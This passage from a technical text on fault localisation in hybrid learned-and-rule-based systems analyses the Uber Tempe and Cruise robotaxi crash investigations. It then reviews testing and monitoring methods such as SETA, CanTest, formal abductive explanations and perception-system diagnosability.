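In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which images, facts or rules they had altered, but investigators of a road accident have to work out what went wrong from whatever the car recorded. Automated driving is a good field for studying this because its developers combine learned components that recognise road users with programmed rules for tracking, planning and braking, and because investigators have published event sequences timed to a fraction of a second. Two well-documented cases involve systems developed by Uber and Cruise. In those systems, a label such as "bicycle" worked much like a concept, and programmed rules determined what the car did with it, although the companies did not necessarily call the systems neuro-symbolic.

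### Tempe, March 2018

Uber's self-driving division was testing a modified Volvo XC90 at night in Tempe, Arizona. An employee behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that label, such as following the lane.

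Two programmed rules affected these predictions. When an object's label changed, the system ignored its earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
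| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it erased the evidence that she was moving across the road. This was a larger problem than the wrong labels themselves, since a car should also avoid bicycles and other vehicles. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right, which was the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan was no longer possible.

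The system now detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g (about 7 m/s²) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. Uber's rules then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, so that the system could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

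### Would one change have prevented the death?

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started to brake more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. But by then Uber had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing between junctions, and stop delaying braking. The simulation therefore can't show which of these changes would have been enough.

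Keeping the earlier positions might alone have prevented the crash. By 2.5 seconds before impact, the sensors had followed the woman for three seconds as she walked towards the car's lane. A rough calculation from the speeds in the NTSB timeline suggests that the car could have stopped within Uber's braking limits if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact. A steady "pedestrian" label might also have been enough, because the old software could sometimes predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement. Both are inferences, since the simulation did not test either change alone.

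Removing only the one-second delay would probably have done little. The next rule still prohibited hard braking when it could not prevent the collision, so the main difference would have been an earlier alert. If Uber had removed that rule too, the result would have depended on the remaining limits. The car travelled about 73 feet in the last 1.2 seconds, which gives these estimates, ignoring any lag in the brakes:

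| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Braking within Uber's limits on force and build-up | About 30 to 35 mph |
| Braking at 0.71 g immediately | About 17 mph |
| Braking at 0.92 g immediately | Stops about five feet short |

The last figure uses the average braking that the police calculated the car could achieve on that road. The second row is much worse than the third because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 0.71 g. An engineer who blamed the delay and removed only that could have left most of the danger in place.

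The evidence is better for the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. These systems were off because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Telephone engineers faced the same kind of feature interaction. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

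Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course. It drove the same model at the correct speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Switching the system on would still have taken some engineering. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

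An attentive operator would probably have prevented the collision as well. Investigators found that nothing blocked the operator's view and that the streetlights lit the woman's path well enough. NTSB estimated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The estimate appears cautious because it matches the time available minus the car's full stopping time of 2.1 seconds. A car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed, so the operator could have started braking about a second later than this assumes.

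Several of Uber's management decisions removed chances to prevent the crash, although no simulation can test the effect of managing safety differently. Uber had no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A second person might have noticed the pedestrian or discouraged the operator from watching television, but this is less certain than the results of the braking tests. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The company also had good reason to expect the situation that its software handled badly, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely met pedestrians crossing between junctions.

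### What the Board named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors and attributed them all to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

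This statement does not name the software rules, although NTSB criticised them in its separate findings. Those findings suggest that NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes, so it judged the danger by the safeguards around the system, and the operator was the main safeguard against a collision. This would explain what the statement names better than the evidence about which change would have prevented the death, because that evidence is at least as good for the Volvo brakes as for an attentive operator.

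That is reasonable for an agency trying to make road tests safer, but it isn't localisation. An engineer looking for the first error would start with the label "vehicle", assigned 5.6 seconds before impact, and might never examine the decision to put only one person in the car. Someone who read only the probable cause might conclude that the software had a minor role.

### San Francisco, October 2023

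The second case involved a driverless taxi with nobody inside, operated in San Francisco by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in the lane next to the taxi and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's review with California's utilities regulator but blacked out many passages to protect business information. The car hit the woman at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, observes in the critique *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

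The second movement was a programmed response. According to the recall report published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, the software's response to a collision depended on who or what was involved, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed. In many cases, the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

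Exponent found that the root cause of the second movement was that the collision detection system wrongly detected a side collision. This triggered a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that was needed. The system had relied on an inaccurate track of the woman's position, and the car's own body was partly hiding her from its lidar at the time.

An error in the car's digital map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it met the location requirement for the manoeuvre without moving. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the system did not accept where the car had stopped.

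Exponent called the misclassified collision type the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, and Cruise described the map error as "not a leading cause". Yet correcting either error might have prevented the dragging. The car would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the collision correctly. With the right map, it would probably have accepted its position and stayed there, although the redactions make this harder to check. If so, asking whether the dragging would have happened without each error gives no reason to rank one above the other. Exponent's ranking is easier to justify on the grounds that the wrong collision type led to the wrong manoeuvre, while the map error only affected how the car carried it out.

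Unlike in the Tempe crash, changing labels did not affect how the car responded after this collision. The car's system classified the woman only intermittently in the last two seconds before the car hit her. But Exponent concluded that this didn't contribute to the second movement, because the rules for that response treated every object that wasn't a vehicle like a pedestrian. Investigators could tell this only because they knew the rules as well as the recorded labels.

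Koopman argues that the rule was unsafe. The car had recently tracked a pedestrian who was then hit by another vehicle, so in his view it should at least have waited for a remote assistant's approval before moving again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. If the rule had required their approval, the wrong collision type and the wrong map might not have led to further harm. Exponent did not assess general safety engineering practice, but it concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

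The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made its wheels turn at different speeds. After 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference put the system into a degraded state that stopped the car. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them after the collision.

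### Could the Cruise car have avoided the first impact?

Exponent and Koopman draw different conclusions from largely the same data. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The car requested braking 0.25 seconds before that impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact.

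Koopman concludes from this that the car could have stopped if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent instead concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline, which came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. The redacted passages may explain the difference. Exponent's argument is stronger for human drivers, who it thought probably could not have reacted and braked in time.

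The Cruise system planned its route by comparing its own path with the predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman. It did not check whether the Nissan might hit the woman, although 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. Exponent counted the failure to anticipate that she might enter the Cruise car's lane as a contributing factor. This failure could occur even if every recorded prediction was correct, because the system never compared the Nissan's predicted path with the woman's.

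Koopman also criticises the Cruise car for speeding up earlier, as the woman first walked across its lane. The car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned component had correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He argues that this was inconsistent with a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take care and reduce speed, or take other action to keep the pedestrian safe. If he is right, an engineer who checked only the prediction would have missed the problem.

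Koopman notes that Exponent reported no hardware or software failure, yet Cruise filed a recall for a software defect the month after the crash. Both statements can be true if the software's specification did not cover a pedestrian lying low in front of the car. According to NHTSA, the recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise said that its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

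### What the records could establish

In Tempe, investigators relied heavily on Uber for information about what had happened inside its system. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company provided a summary of the relevant data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of sensor information that they used to build the timeline. They found that the recorded speeds matched data from the Volvo's separate control modules. But the modules did not record how Uber's software had labelled the woman, so investigators could not use them to confirm that part of the timeline.

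Independent records were more useful for checking the operator's account. She told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed no interaction at the time, and records from the streaming provider showed that a programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip.

Even a detailed timeline left some questions open. It shows the label at each moment but not what in the sensor data led the system to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Because of a short communication delay, NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had started before the operator took control. It also could not determine whether the woman had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake.

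The recordings from San Francisco were good, but Cruise did not explain them properly to regulators. A second review, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials on 3 October. The staff at those meetings planned to play a full video and rely on it to show what had happened. In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. One reason it gave was that Cruise had failed to disclose the car's second movement.

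Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. However, Cruise and its parent company had hired the firm, and it did not interview the officials who had attended the meetings. Although investigators could time the car's movements to hundredths of a second, they could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown the department the day after the accident.

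Neither case shows how often such failures occur, because investigators chose them for their severity and public importance. Crash counts alone do not show this either. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. By 9 January 2026, the California DMV had received 915 collision reports from companies testing automated vehicles. Companies have ten days to report any collision that causes damage, injury or death. The NTSB took 20 months to complete its report on the Tempe crash, so a company's initial report is unlikely to establish which component was at fault.

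## How well can testing locate the component at fault?

Unlike accident investigators, engineers who test a system before it reaches the road can rerun the same scene, change one thing at a time and record what every component does.

The two most common kinds of test make little use of this. An end-to-end test runs the whole system on an input and checks the final output. It can reveal that the car drove through a red light, but not which of the possible faults was responsible. An isolated test runs a single component on inputs that an engineer has prepared. A failure points to that component, but the test misses failures that arise from a combination of components. In the earlier example, the car drove on only because the rule that lowered "pedestrian" scores after dark was combined with the retrained network. Each would have passed its own test, the network on night images and the rule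 on the old network's scores.

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, therefore test components while the whole system runs. Their evidence comes from systems made entirely of neural networks. Of the methods below, only formal explanation was designed for systems in which a neural network's output feeds into rules.

### Comparing a run with a disturbed copy

Nobody can specify what a detector should output for every photograph, but most people would agree that adding a little fog shouldn't change its label from speed sign to signal. Software testers call this kind of requirement a metamorphic relation. It links the outputs for an input and an altered version of it, so an engineer can check it without knowing the correct output for either.

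SETA, which stands for State-based Execution Trace Analysis, uses these relations to divide failures among components:

1. Run the system on an image and record which components ran and what they produced.
2. Alter the image, for example by adding fog, and run the system again.
3. For each component i, set Sᵢ to 1 if its two outputs satisfy all its relations and to 0 if they break any.
4. Multiply the components' scores to get S for the whole system. If S is 0, count a system failure.
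5. Over all images and alterations, calculate the failure contribution FCᵢ, which is the share of system failures in which component i broke a relation.
6. Divide by the total for all components to get the attribution score, αᵢ = FCᵢ / (FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FCₘ).

For example, suppose a detector and a classifier go through 100 foggy reruns, and at least one of them breaks a relation in 40. The detector does so in 30 of the 40 and the classifier in 20, with both doing so in 10. Their failure contributions are 0.75 and 0.5, and their attribution scores are 0.6 and 0.4. (The published algorithm also adds a point when a component runs in one version but not the other.)

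Chowdhury and D'Souza tried this on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects along the track, and five classifiers examine particular kinds of object more closely. For instance, if the detector finds a speed sign, it calls a classifier that reads the limit. The researchers added simulated weather, blur and noise to railway scenes from a public collection. Only two of the classifiers ran during the experiment. The table gives four of the ten published sets of attribution scores.

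| Alteration | Object detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.103 |

The scores in each row should add up to 1 by definition, but they don't, and neither do each component's scores across all ten alterations. The paper also describes the scores as each model's erroneous predictions, so they may be error rates that were never divided by the total. If so, dividing them by the total would give the detector 53% of the attribution in fog, 68% under impulse noise, and the largest share under every alteration. But the detector isn't necessarily the worst component. It runs on every image, while the classifiers run only when it calls them, so it has more chances to break a relation.

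The second test used small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with correct labels, so the right answer was known. Three networks classified altered versions of the photographs, and SETA estimated each network's accuracy from how often its output stayed the same.

| Network | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
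| Custom network | 81.33% | 80.00% |

The estimates are all within two points of the true values, and all too high. One likely reason is that a network that gives the same wrong answer twice counts as consistent. The paper uses the estimates to name the custom network as the worst of the three, but VGG16 was slightly worse. The two were so close that this mistake matters little. A bigger limitation is that none of the three networks depends on another's output, so the test can't show whether SETA handles errors that spread from one component to another.

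### What consistency leaves out

In SETA, any component's deviation counts as a system failure, even if the final output is unchanged. If fog makes the network miss a pedestrian at a red light, the car still stops for the light, but SETA would attribute a system failure to the network. That may help someone looking for weak components, but it doesn't show which component makes the car drive through red lights. To find that out, an engineer could keep only the runs in which the car's action changed.

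SETA can also attribute one component's error partly to another. If fog makes the detector draw its box around the wrong part of a sign, the classifier receives a different image and may well give a different answer. SETA then counts both changes. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores are correlations and don't establish what caused a failure. They also warn against automatically blaming the first component to break a relation, because an earlier one may have made a subtle error that its relations didn't cover.

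The relations for the railway detector leave a particularly large gap. They require that every object found in the altered image also be found in the original, with the same label and nearly the same position. This allows for objects hidden by fog, but a detector that finds nothing at all in fog also satisfies every relation. The failure to detect a speed sign might still be noticed because the sign's classifier never ran, but the failure to detect a person wouldn't be if the system has no classifier for people.

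A hybrid's inference layer would need a different test. If fog lowers the value of the concept "red light" from 0.9 to 0.1 on an otherwise empty road, the layer's output changes from "stop" to "go". A relation that required a stable output would mark the layer as faulty, although it applied its rule correctly. The engineer can avoid this by checking the layer's output against one recalculated from the concept values.

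### Correcting one output and rerunning the rest

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* replaces the comparison between two runs with a counterfactual test. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, present CanTest, a program for testing agents that follow spoken-style directions through a building, such as "go to the sofa in the living room". They don't present the agents as neuro-symbolic, but they divide each one into four capabilities that resemble the components of a hybrid. CanTest has a separate check, which testers call an oracle, for each capability:

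- For perception, it compares the objects the agent recognised, and their positions in the image, with the output of another image-recognition model.
- For memory, a language model compares what the agent remembers with a record of what it passed.
- For planning, it compares the agent's intended route with a near-optimal route calculated from a complete map.
- For decision, it compares the agent's next action with the agent's own plan.

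The check on decisions separates them cleanly from planning, because an agent that faithfully follows a bad plan has made no decision error.

When an agent fails to reach its target, CanTest lists every output that failed a check. It then replaces each one in turn with the expected output, keeps the earlier steps unchanged and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent now succeeds, CanTest counts the original output as an error that caused the failure. When several errors qualify, it attributes the failure to the earliest.

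Suppose an agent mistakes an armchair for the sofa at step 4, stores the wrong location at step 6 and plans a route to the armchair at step 9. Correcting either the perception at step 4 or the plan at step 9 leads it to the sofa. CanTest names perception, the earlier of the two. This rule is sensible when the later error follows from the earlier one, but less convincing when the errors are independent, because either correction then explains the failure equally well. The formula also compares only step numbers, so it doesn't determine which capability to name when two errors at the same step both qualify.

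Chen and colleagues ran three navigation agents in simulated homes built from scans of real ones. A language model wrote the directions, and CanTest kept modifying those most likely to cause failures. The team compared CanTest with random generation and two existing test generators, BehAVExplor and VLATest. VLATest was the strongest competitor, and the team added CanTest's checks to it so that it could attribute failures too.

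| Agent | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision | Total for CanTest | Total for VLATest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 72.2 | 66.3 | 52.5 | 59.5 | 250.5 | 203.1 |
| MGDM | 74.7 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 244.8 | 198.3 |
| Mem2Ego | 61.4 | 42.8 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 233.7 | 174.8 |

CanTest found 23% to 34% more failures than VLATest. This is good evidence that it generates harder tests, but it doesn't show that the attributions are correct. Both totals rely on the same checks and the same attribution rule, so a mistake in the checks or the rule would affect both totals.

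### Do the repairs confirm the attributions?

As evidence that the checks are accurate, Chen and colleagues replaced the faulty outputs in the failed runs with the expected ones and counted how many runs then succeeded. Success rates ranged from 81.3% for memory errors in ApexNav to 96.7% for decision errors in Mem2Ego.

These figures are weaker confirmation than they seem, because CanTest had named an error only if correcting it made the run succeed. Repeating the correction should therefore work almost every time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rates are lower for perception, memory and planning because errors there spread to later steps. That doesn't explain why up to 19% of the runs passed the first test and failed the second. The simulator or the agents may behave slightly differently from run to run, or the two corrections may have differed. In either case, a single rerun would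 be weak evidence about any one failure.

The expected outputs can be wrong as well. For perception, they come from another learned model, which may make the same mistakes as the agent. For planning, the expected output is a route based on a complete map that the agent doesn't have. An agent that looks for the kitchen behind the nearest door has planned reasonably, but the check would count this as a planning error if the map shows the kitchen upstairs. Correcting the plan might make the run succeed by supplying information no planner could have worked out. The same problem arose when people's corrections to the last component of the captioning program made up for mistakes elsewhere.

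CanTest also assumes that exactly one capability is responsible for each failure. Suppose an agent heads for the wrong room and would also have stopped too early in the right one. The run would still fail if either error alone were corrected, so CanTest would identify neither as the cause. The reported gains over VLATest match the sums in the table, and the paper states that all the failures could be attributed, so apparently such failures either didn't occur or weren't included in the totals. Testing pairs of corrections would find them but would take many more reruns. A run with 20 suspect outputs needs 20 reruns to test each correction alone and another 190 to test every pair.

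Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an expert source of correct outputs and that they have tried it only in simulation. They suggest that in real buildings, people could label a few important outputs by hand.

### Proving which inputs were enough

A program can sometimes prove which parts of the input made a decision inevitable, without changing an output to see what happens. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this for hybrids in which a network feeds rules. It uses abductive explanations, which are sets of input features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. Each set is minimal, so dropping any feature would lose the guarantee.

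The method works backwards from the answer to the inputs. In one example, a network reads handwritten binary digits, and a rule decides whether the first of two three-digit numbers is greater than the second. The numbers are 000 and 101, so the answer is "no". A logic solver finds the smallest set of digits that forces this answer, which is the first digit of each number. A number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4, so the other four digits don't matter. A second program then takes the images of the two first digits and finds, for each one separately, a set of pixels that guarantees the network's reading.

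In the driving example, if the car stops for a red light on an empty road, the explanation would be "red light" alone, followed by the pixels that forced the network to report it. The car goes only if both concepts are absent, so the explanation of a wrong "go" contains both "no pedestrian" and "no red light" without indicating which is false. The method establishes why the system reached its decision, but an engineer still has to compare the concepts with what was on the street to find the error.

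The pixels could help with that comparison. If a network has learned to output "red light" for pedestrians, the pixels that guarantee "red light" might lie on a person's coat. But a decision usually has many minimal explanations, and which one the program finds depends on the order in which it tries to remove pixels. Paul and colleagues report that if it starts at the top of the image, most of the remaining pixels lie near the bottom. They chose to try removing dark pixels and those near the edges first. This gives clearer pictures, but the location of the remaining pixels partly reflects that choice.

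They tested the method on six tasks that involved comparing binary numbers, checking whether a string of digits fits a pattern, and finding the length of the shortest path through a small Pacman grid while avoiding ghosts. The table shows the average time for one explanation on a laptop. A proof for "all images" holds for any input that shares the chosen pixels, and one for "similar images" holds only within a set distance of the original. The last column is for SHAP, an approximate explanation tool, applied to the whole hybrid without using its structure.

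| Task | All images | Similar images | SHAP on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare numbers, 6 digits in all | 2 min 4 s | 1 min 54 s | 8 min 55 s |
| Compare numbers, 8 digits in all | 2 min 25 s | 2 min 10 s | 21 min 25 s |
| First pattern, 6 digits | 50 s | 48 s | 8 min 31 s |
| First pattern, 8 digits | 1 min 3 s | 1 min 26 s | 16 min 37 s |
| Second pattern, 10 digits | 2 min 42 s | 2 min 18 s | 25 min 53 s |
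| Pacman, 25 squares | 8 min 13 s | 10 min 4 s | 20 h 45 min |

Explaining the rules first saves work, because the second program can ignore most of the images. In the Pacman task, an average of 18% of the squares, or four or five out of 25, were enough to determine the answer. Using SHAP on only the squares or digits that the solver had selected took about a second, but this loses the guarantee for the pixels.

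The networks were tiny. The one that read digits had two layers of ten units each, or about 8,000 adjustable weights, while the custom network in the SETA test had more than a million. Paul and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to do the same tasks without rules, but those had to be so large that the program could not produce formal explanations for them in a reasonable time. A detector for street scenes would presumably be too large as well.

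The method also requires a separate input for each symbol, such as one image per digit. It would need further work to handle a driving network that reads "pedestrian" and "red light" from the same photograph, or a car that combines probabilities instead of definite concept values. The six hybrids answered at least 99.5% of their test cases correctly, so the experiments mostly tested explanations of correct answers.

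### Cross-checking components while the system runs

All these methods need either a rerun or several minutes of computing, and there isn't time for either while a car is in traffic. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) look for faults while the car is driving by comparing components that should agree. If a camera detector reports an obstacle and a lidar detector reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to identify which.

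The theory for identifying faulty components comes from work on computers with many processors that test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapted it to perception. A system is t-diagnosable if, whenever no more than t units are faulty, an engineer can identify all of them from any possible set of test results. This requires that no set of results be compatible with two different groups of up to t faulty units.

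Two detectors and one comparison don't meet the condition even for t = 1, because the comparison fails whether the camera or the lidar is faulty. Adding a radar detector and comparing all three pairs helps. Assume that a comparison always passes when both detectors are right, always fails when exactly one is wrong, and may pass or fail when both are wrong.

| Faulty | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
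|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar, with the same mistake | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Each single fault produces its own pattern, so the system is 1-diagnosable. It isn't 2-diagnosable, because the last two rows are identical. If the camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian that the radar has detected, the results suggest that the radar is at fault, although it is the only one of the three that works. An engineer could identify any two faults by comparing every pair of five detectors, since the three working detectors would always agree with one another and disagree with the rest.

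The guarantee depends on how reliable the comparisons are. Antonante and colleagues also describe a weaker kind of test, which they note is the easiest to build. It always passes when nothing is wrong but may pass or fail when something is. With only such tests, every comparison could pass despite a faulty camera, just as it would in a system without faults, so no number of detectors could guarantee that even a single fault would be identified.

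When the test results are ambiguous, the simplest version of the program picks the smallest set of faults that explains them. This resembles the 1987 methods for circuits, but it doesn't need a model that predicts what each component should output. Like those methods, it can miss the true cause when that is a rarer combination of faults.

A second version uses probabilities. Each fault has some chance of making a test fail, say 0.9, and each working component has some chance of causing a false alarm, say 0.05. If only the camera is faulty, the comparison with the lidar passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. If both are faulty, it passes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In this model, a second fault makes a misleading pass less likely. That is reasonable for independent mistakes, but if fog hides a pedestrian from both detectors, the test is almost certain to pass. Antonante and colleagues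 allow for other models and report that this one works well in practice, but an engineer worried about common causes would need a model that includes them.

They tested the approach on Baidu's Apollo software by recreating several realistic faults in a driving simulator. Apollo combines learned components with conventional programs, so it is closer to a hybrid than the systems in the SETA and CanTest experiments. They report that some of their algorithms identified faults more accurately than common alternatives, gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident in realistic scenarios, and typically ran in less than five milliseconds.

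Comparing outputs over time improved the results slightly. For example, an obstacle shouldn't vanish while it is still in view, and testing for that doesn't require a second sensor. In Tempe, a similar test for changing labels could have raised an alarm several times in the last five seconds before the crash. It would have pointed to a classification problem, but not to the most harmful defect, which was the rule that erased the woman's earlier positions.

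### When one stage can fail for two reasons

Finding the stage where a run went wrong may not reveal the cause. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026) argue this in *Position* about vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements. These models are single networks, not hybrids, and researchers usually judge them by how often the robot completes its task.

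A robot that fails to pick up a cup may have misunderstood which cup to take, or it may have chosen the right one and gripped it badly. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. Some tests divide the task into stages, such as approaching, grasping and lifting, but Chen, Manchester and Chen point out that a failure at the grasping stage could still have either cause. Successes are ambiguous too. A robot may handle an object well because it has learned how objects behave or because the test closely resembles its training. Even an object absent from the robot's own training data may have appeared in the images used to train the underlying model.

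One proposal is to vary one factor while holding the other constant. An engineer would test understanding by changing the wording of an instruction while keeping the objects the same, and test physical skill by keeping the instruction and changing a cup's weight or the friction of the table. With an instruction such as "pick up the heavier cup", an observer can score both by recording which cup the robot reached for and, separately, whether it lifted the cup without dropping it.

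The paper reports no new experiments, and its title, which says these models "cannot be verified" to reason physically, is stronger than its argument. The paper shows that current tests don't separate the explanations, but it also describes tests that might. A hybrid would make part of this easier, because its record would contain a symbol for the chosen cup. It would still be hard to tell why the perception component produced a wrong symbol, since the cause could be a poor view of the cup or a misunderstanding of "heavier".

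### What would count as the right answer?

Researchers need failures with known causes to measure how often a method finds the component at fault. The methods differ in what they require and in how their developers checked them.

| Method | What the engineer has to supply | What the result identifies | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETA | Relations for each component and a set of alterations | Components whose output often changes | Known accuracy of three independent classifiers |
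| CanTest | An expected output for each capability at each step | The earliest error whose correction rescues the run | Repeated corrections |
| Formal explanations | The rules, the network's weights and a separate input for each symbol | Inputs that guarantee the decision | Proof |
| Perception monitoring | Overlapping components, comparisons and a list of possible faults | A set of faults that fits the test results | Faults recreated in a simulator |

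Only the last of these experiments used a system of connected components with known faults. A proof is stronger than any experiment, but it proves only that certain inputs were sufficient for a decision, and that decision may have been correct.

In *NeSy-CSA*, Chu, He and colleagues (2026) study why a simulated situation became dangerous, a question they accept has no standard answer. Their tool combines a language model with small symbolic programs and identifies conditions in the scenario, such as excessive speed, rather than components. To test an explanation, they change those conditions by a limited amount, rerun the simulation and check whether the danger disappears or the agent's score improves. On these two measures, they report gains of 18% and 14% over methods based on language models alone.

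This shows that an explanation is useful for preventing the outcome, but it can favor the wrong explanation. Driving more slowly would prevent many collisions, including some that happened because the network missed a pedestrian. Limiting the size of the change reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. CanTest's repairs have the same weakness, because a perfect route can let an agent succeed despite many kinds of mistakes.

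Researchers could get firmer evidence by planting faults. The backdoor experiments described earlier did something similar by corrupting the training data and leaving the rules alone. Planting a fault in the symbolic part is even simpler, because an engineer can change one "or" to "and" and know exactly what is wrong. A fair test would need faults in the network, the rules and the threshold, and some pairs of faults that cause failure only together.

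Even then, the planted fault may not be the only correct answer. In the earlier case of the half-hidden red light, either a higher score from the network or a lower threshold would have stopped the car. If the raised threshold were the planted fault, a method that identified the network would still have found a real cause and should not be marked wrong. The scoring would have to accept every correction that prevents the failure, and record separately whether the method found the planted fault.

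## How well can failures be traced when a language model calls tools and solvers?

In most of the tests above, the learned components produced labels, positions or movements. When a language model calls a tool, it produces text instead, and one request passes through four steps:

1. The model interprets the request and decides which facts and rules matter.
2. It translates them into a database query, a program or a logical formula.
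3. The symbolic program executes the translation.
4. The model interprets the result and writes an answer.

An engineer can repeat the tool's or solver's execution and check it exactly. The other steps depend on how the model reads and writes language, and exact execution does not correct a misreading.

### A valid proof of a wrong answer

Suppose a building has the rule "No visitor may enter unless escorted". Under this rule, an escort is necessary but may not be enough. A correct translation is "for every visitor x, if x may enter, then x is escorted". The model reverses the condition and writes "for every visitor x, if x is escorted, then x may enter".

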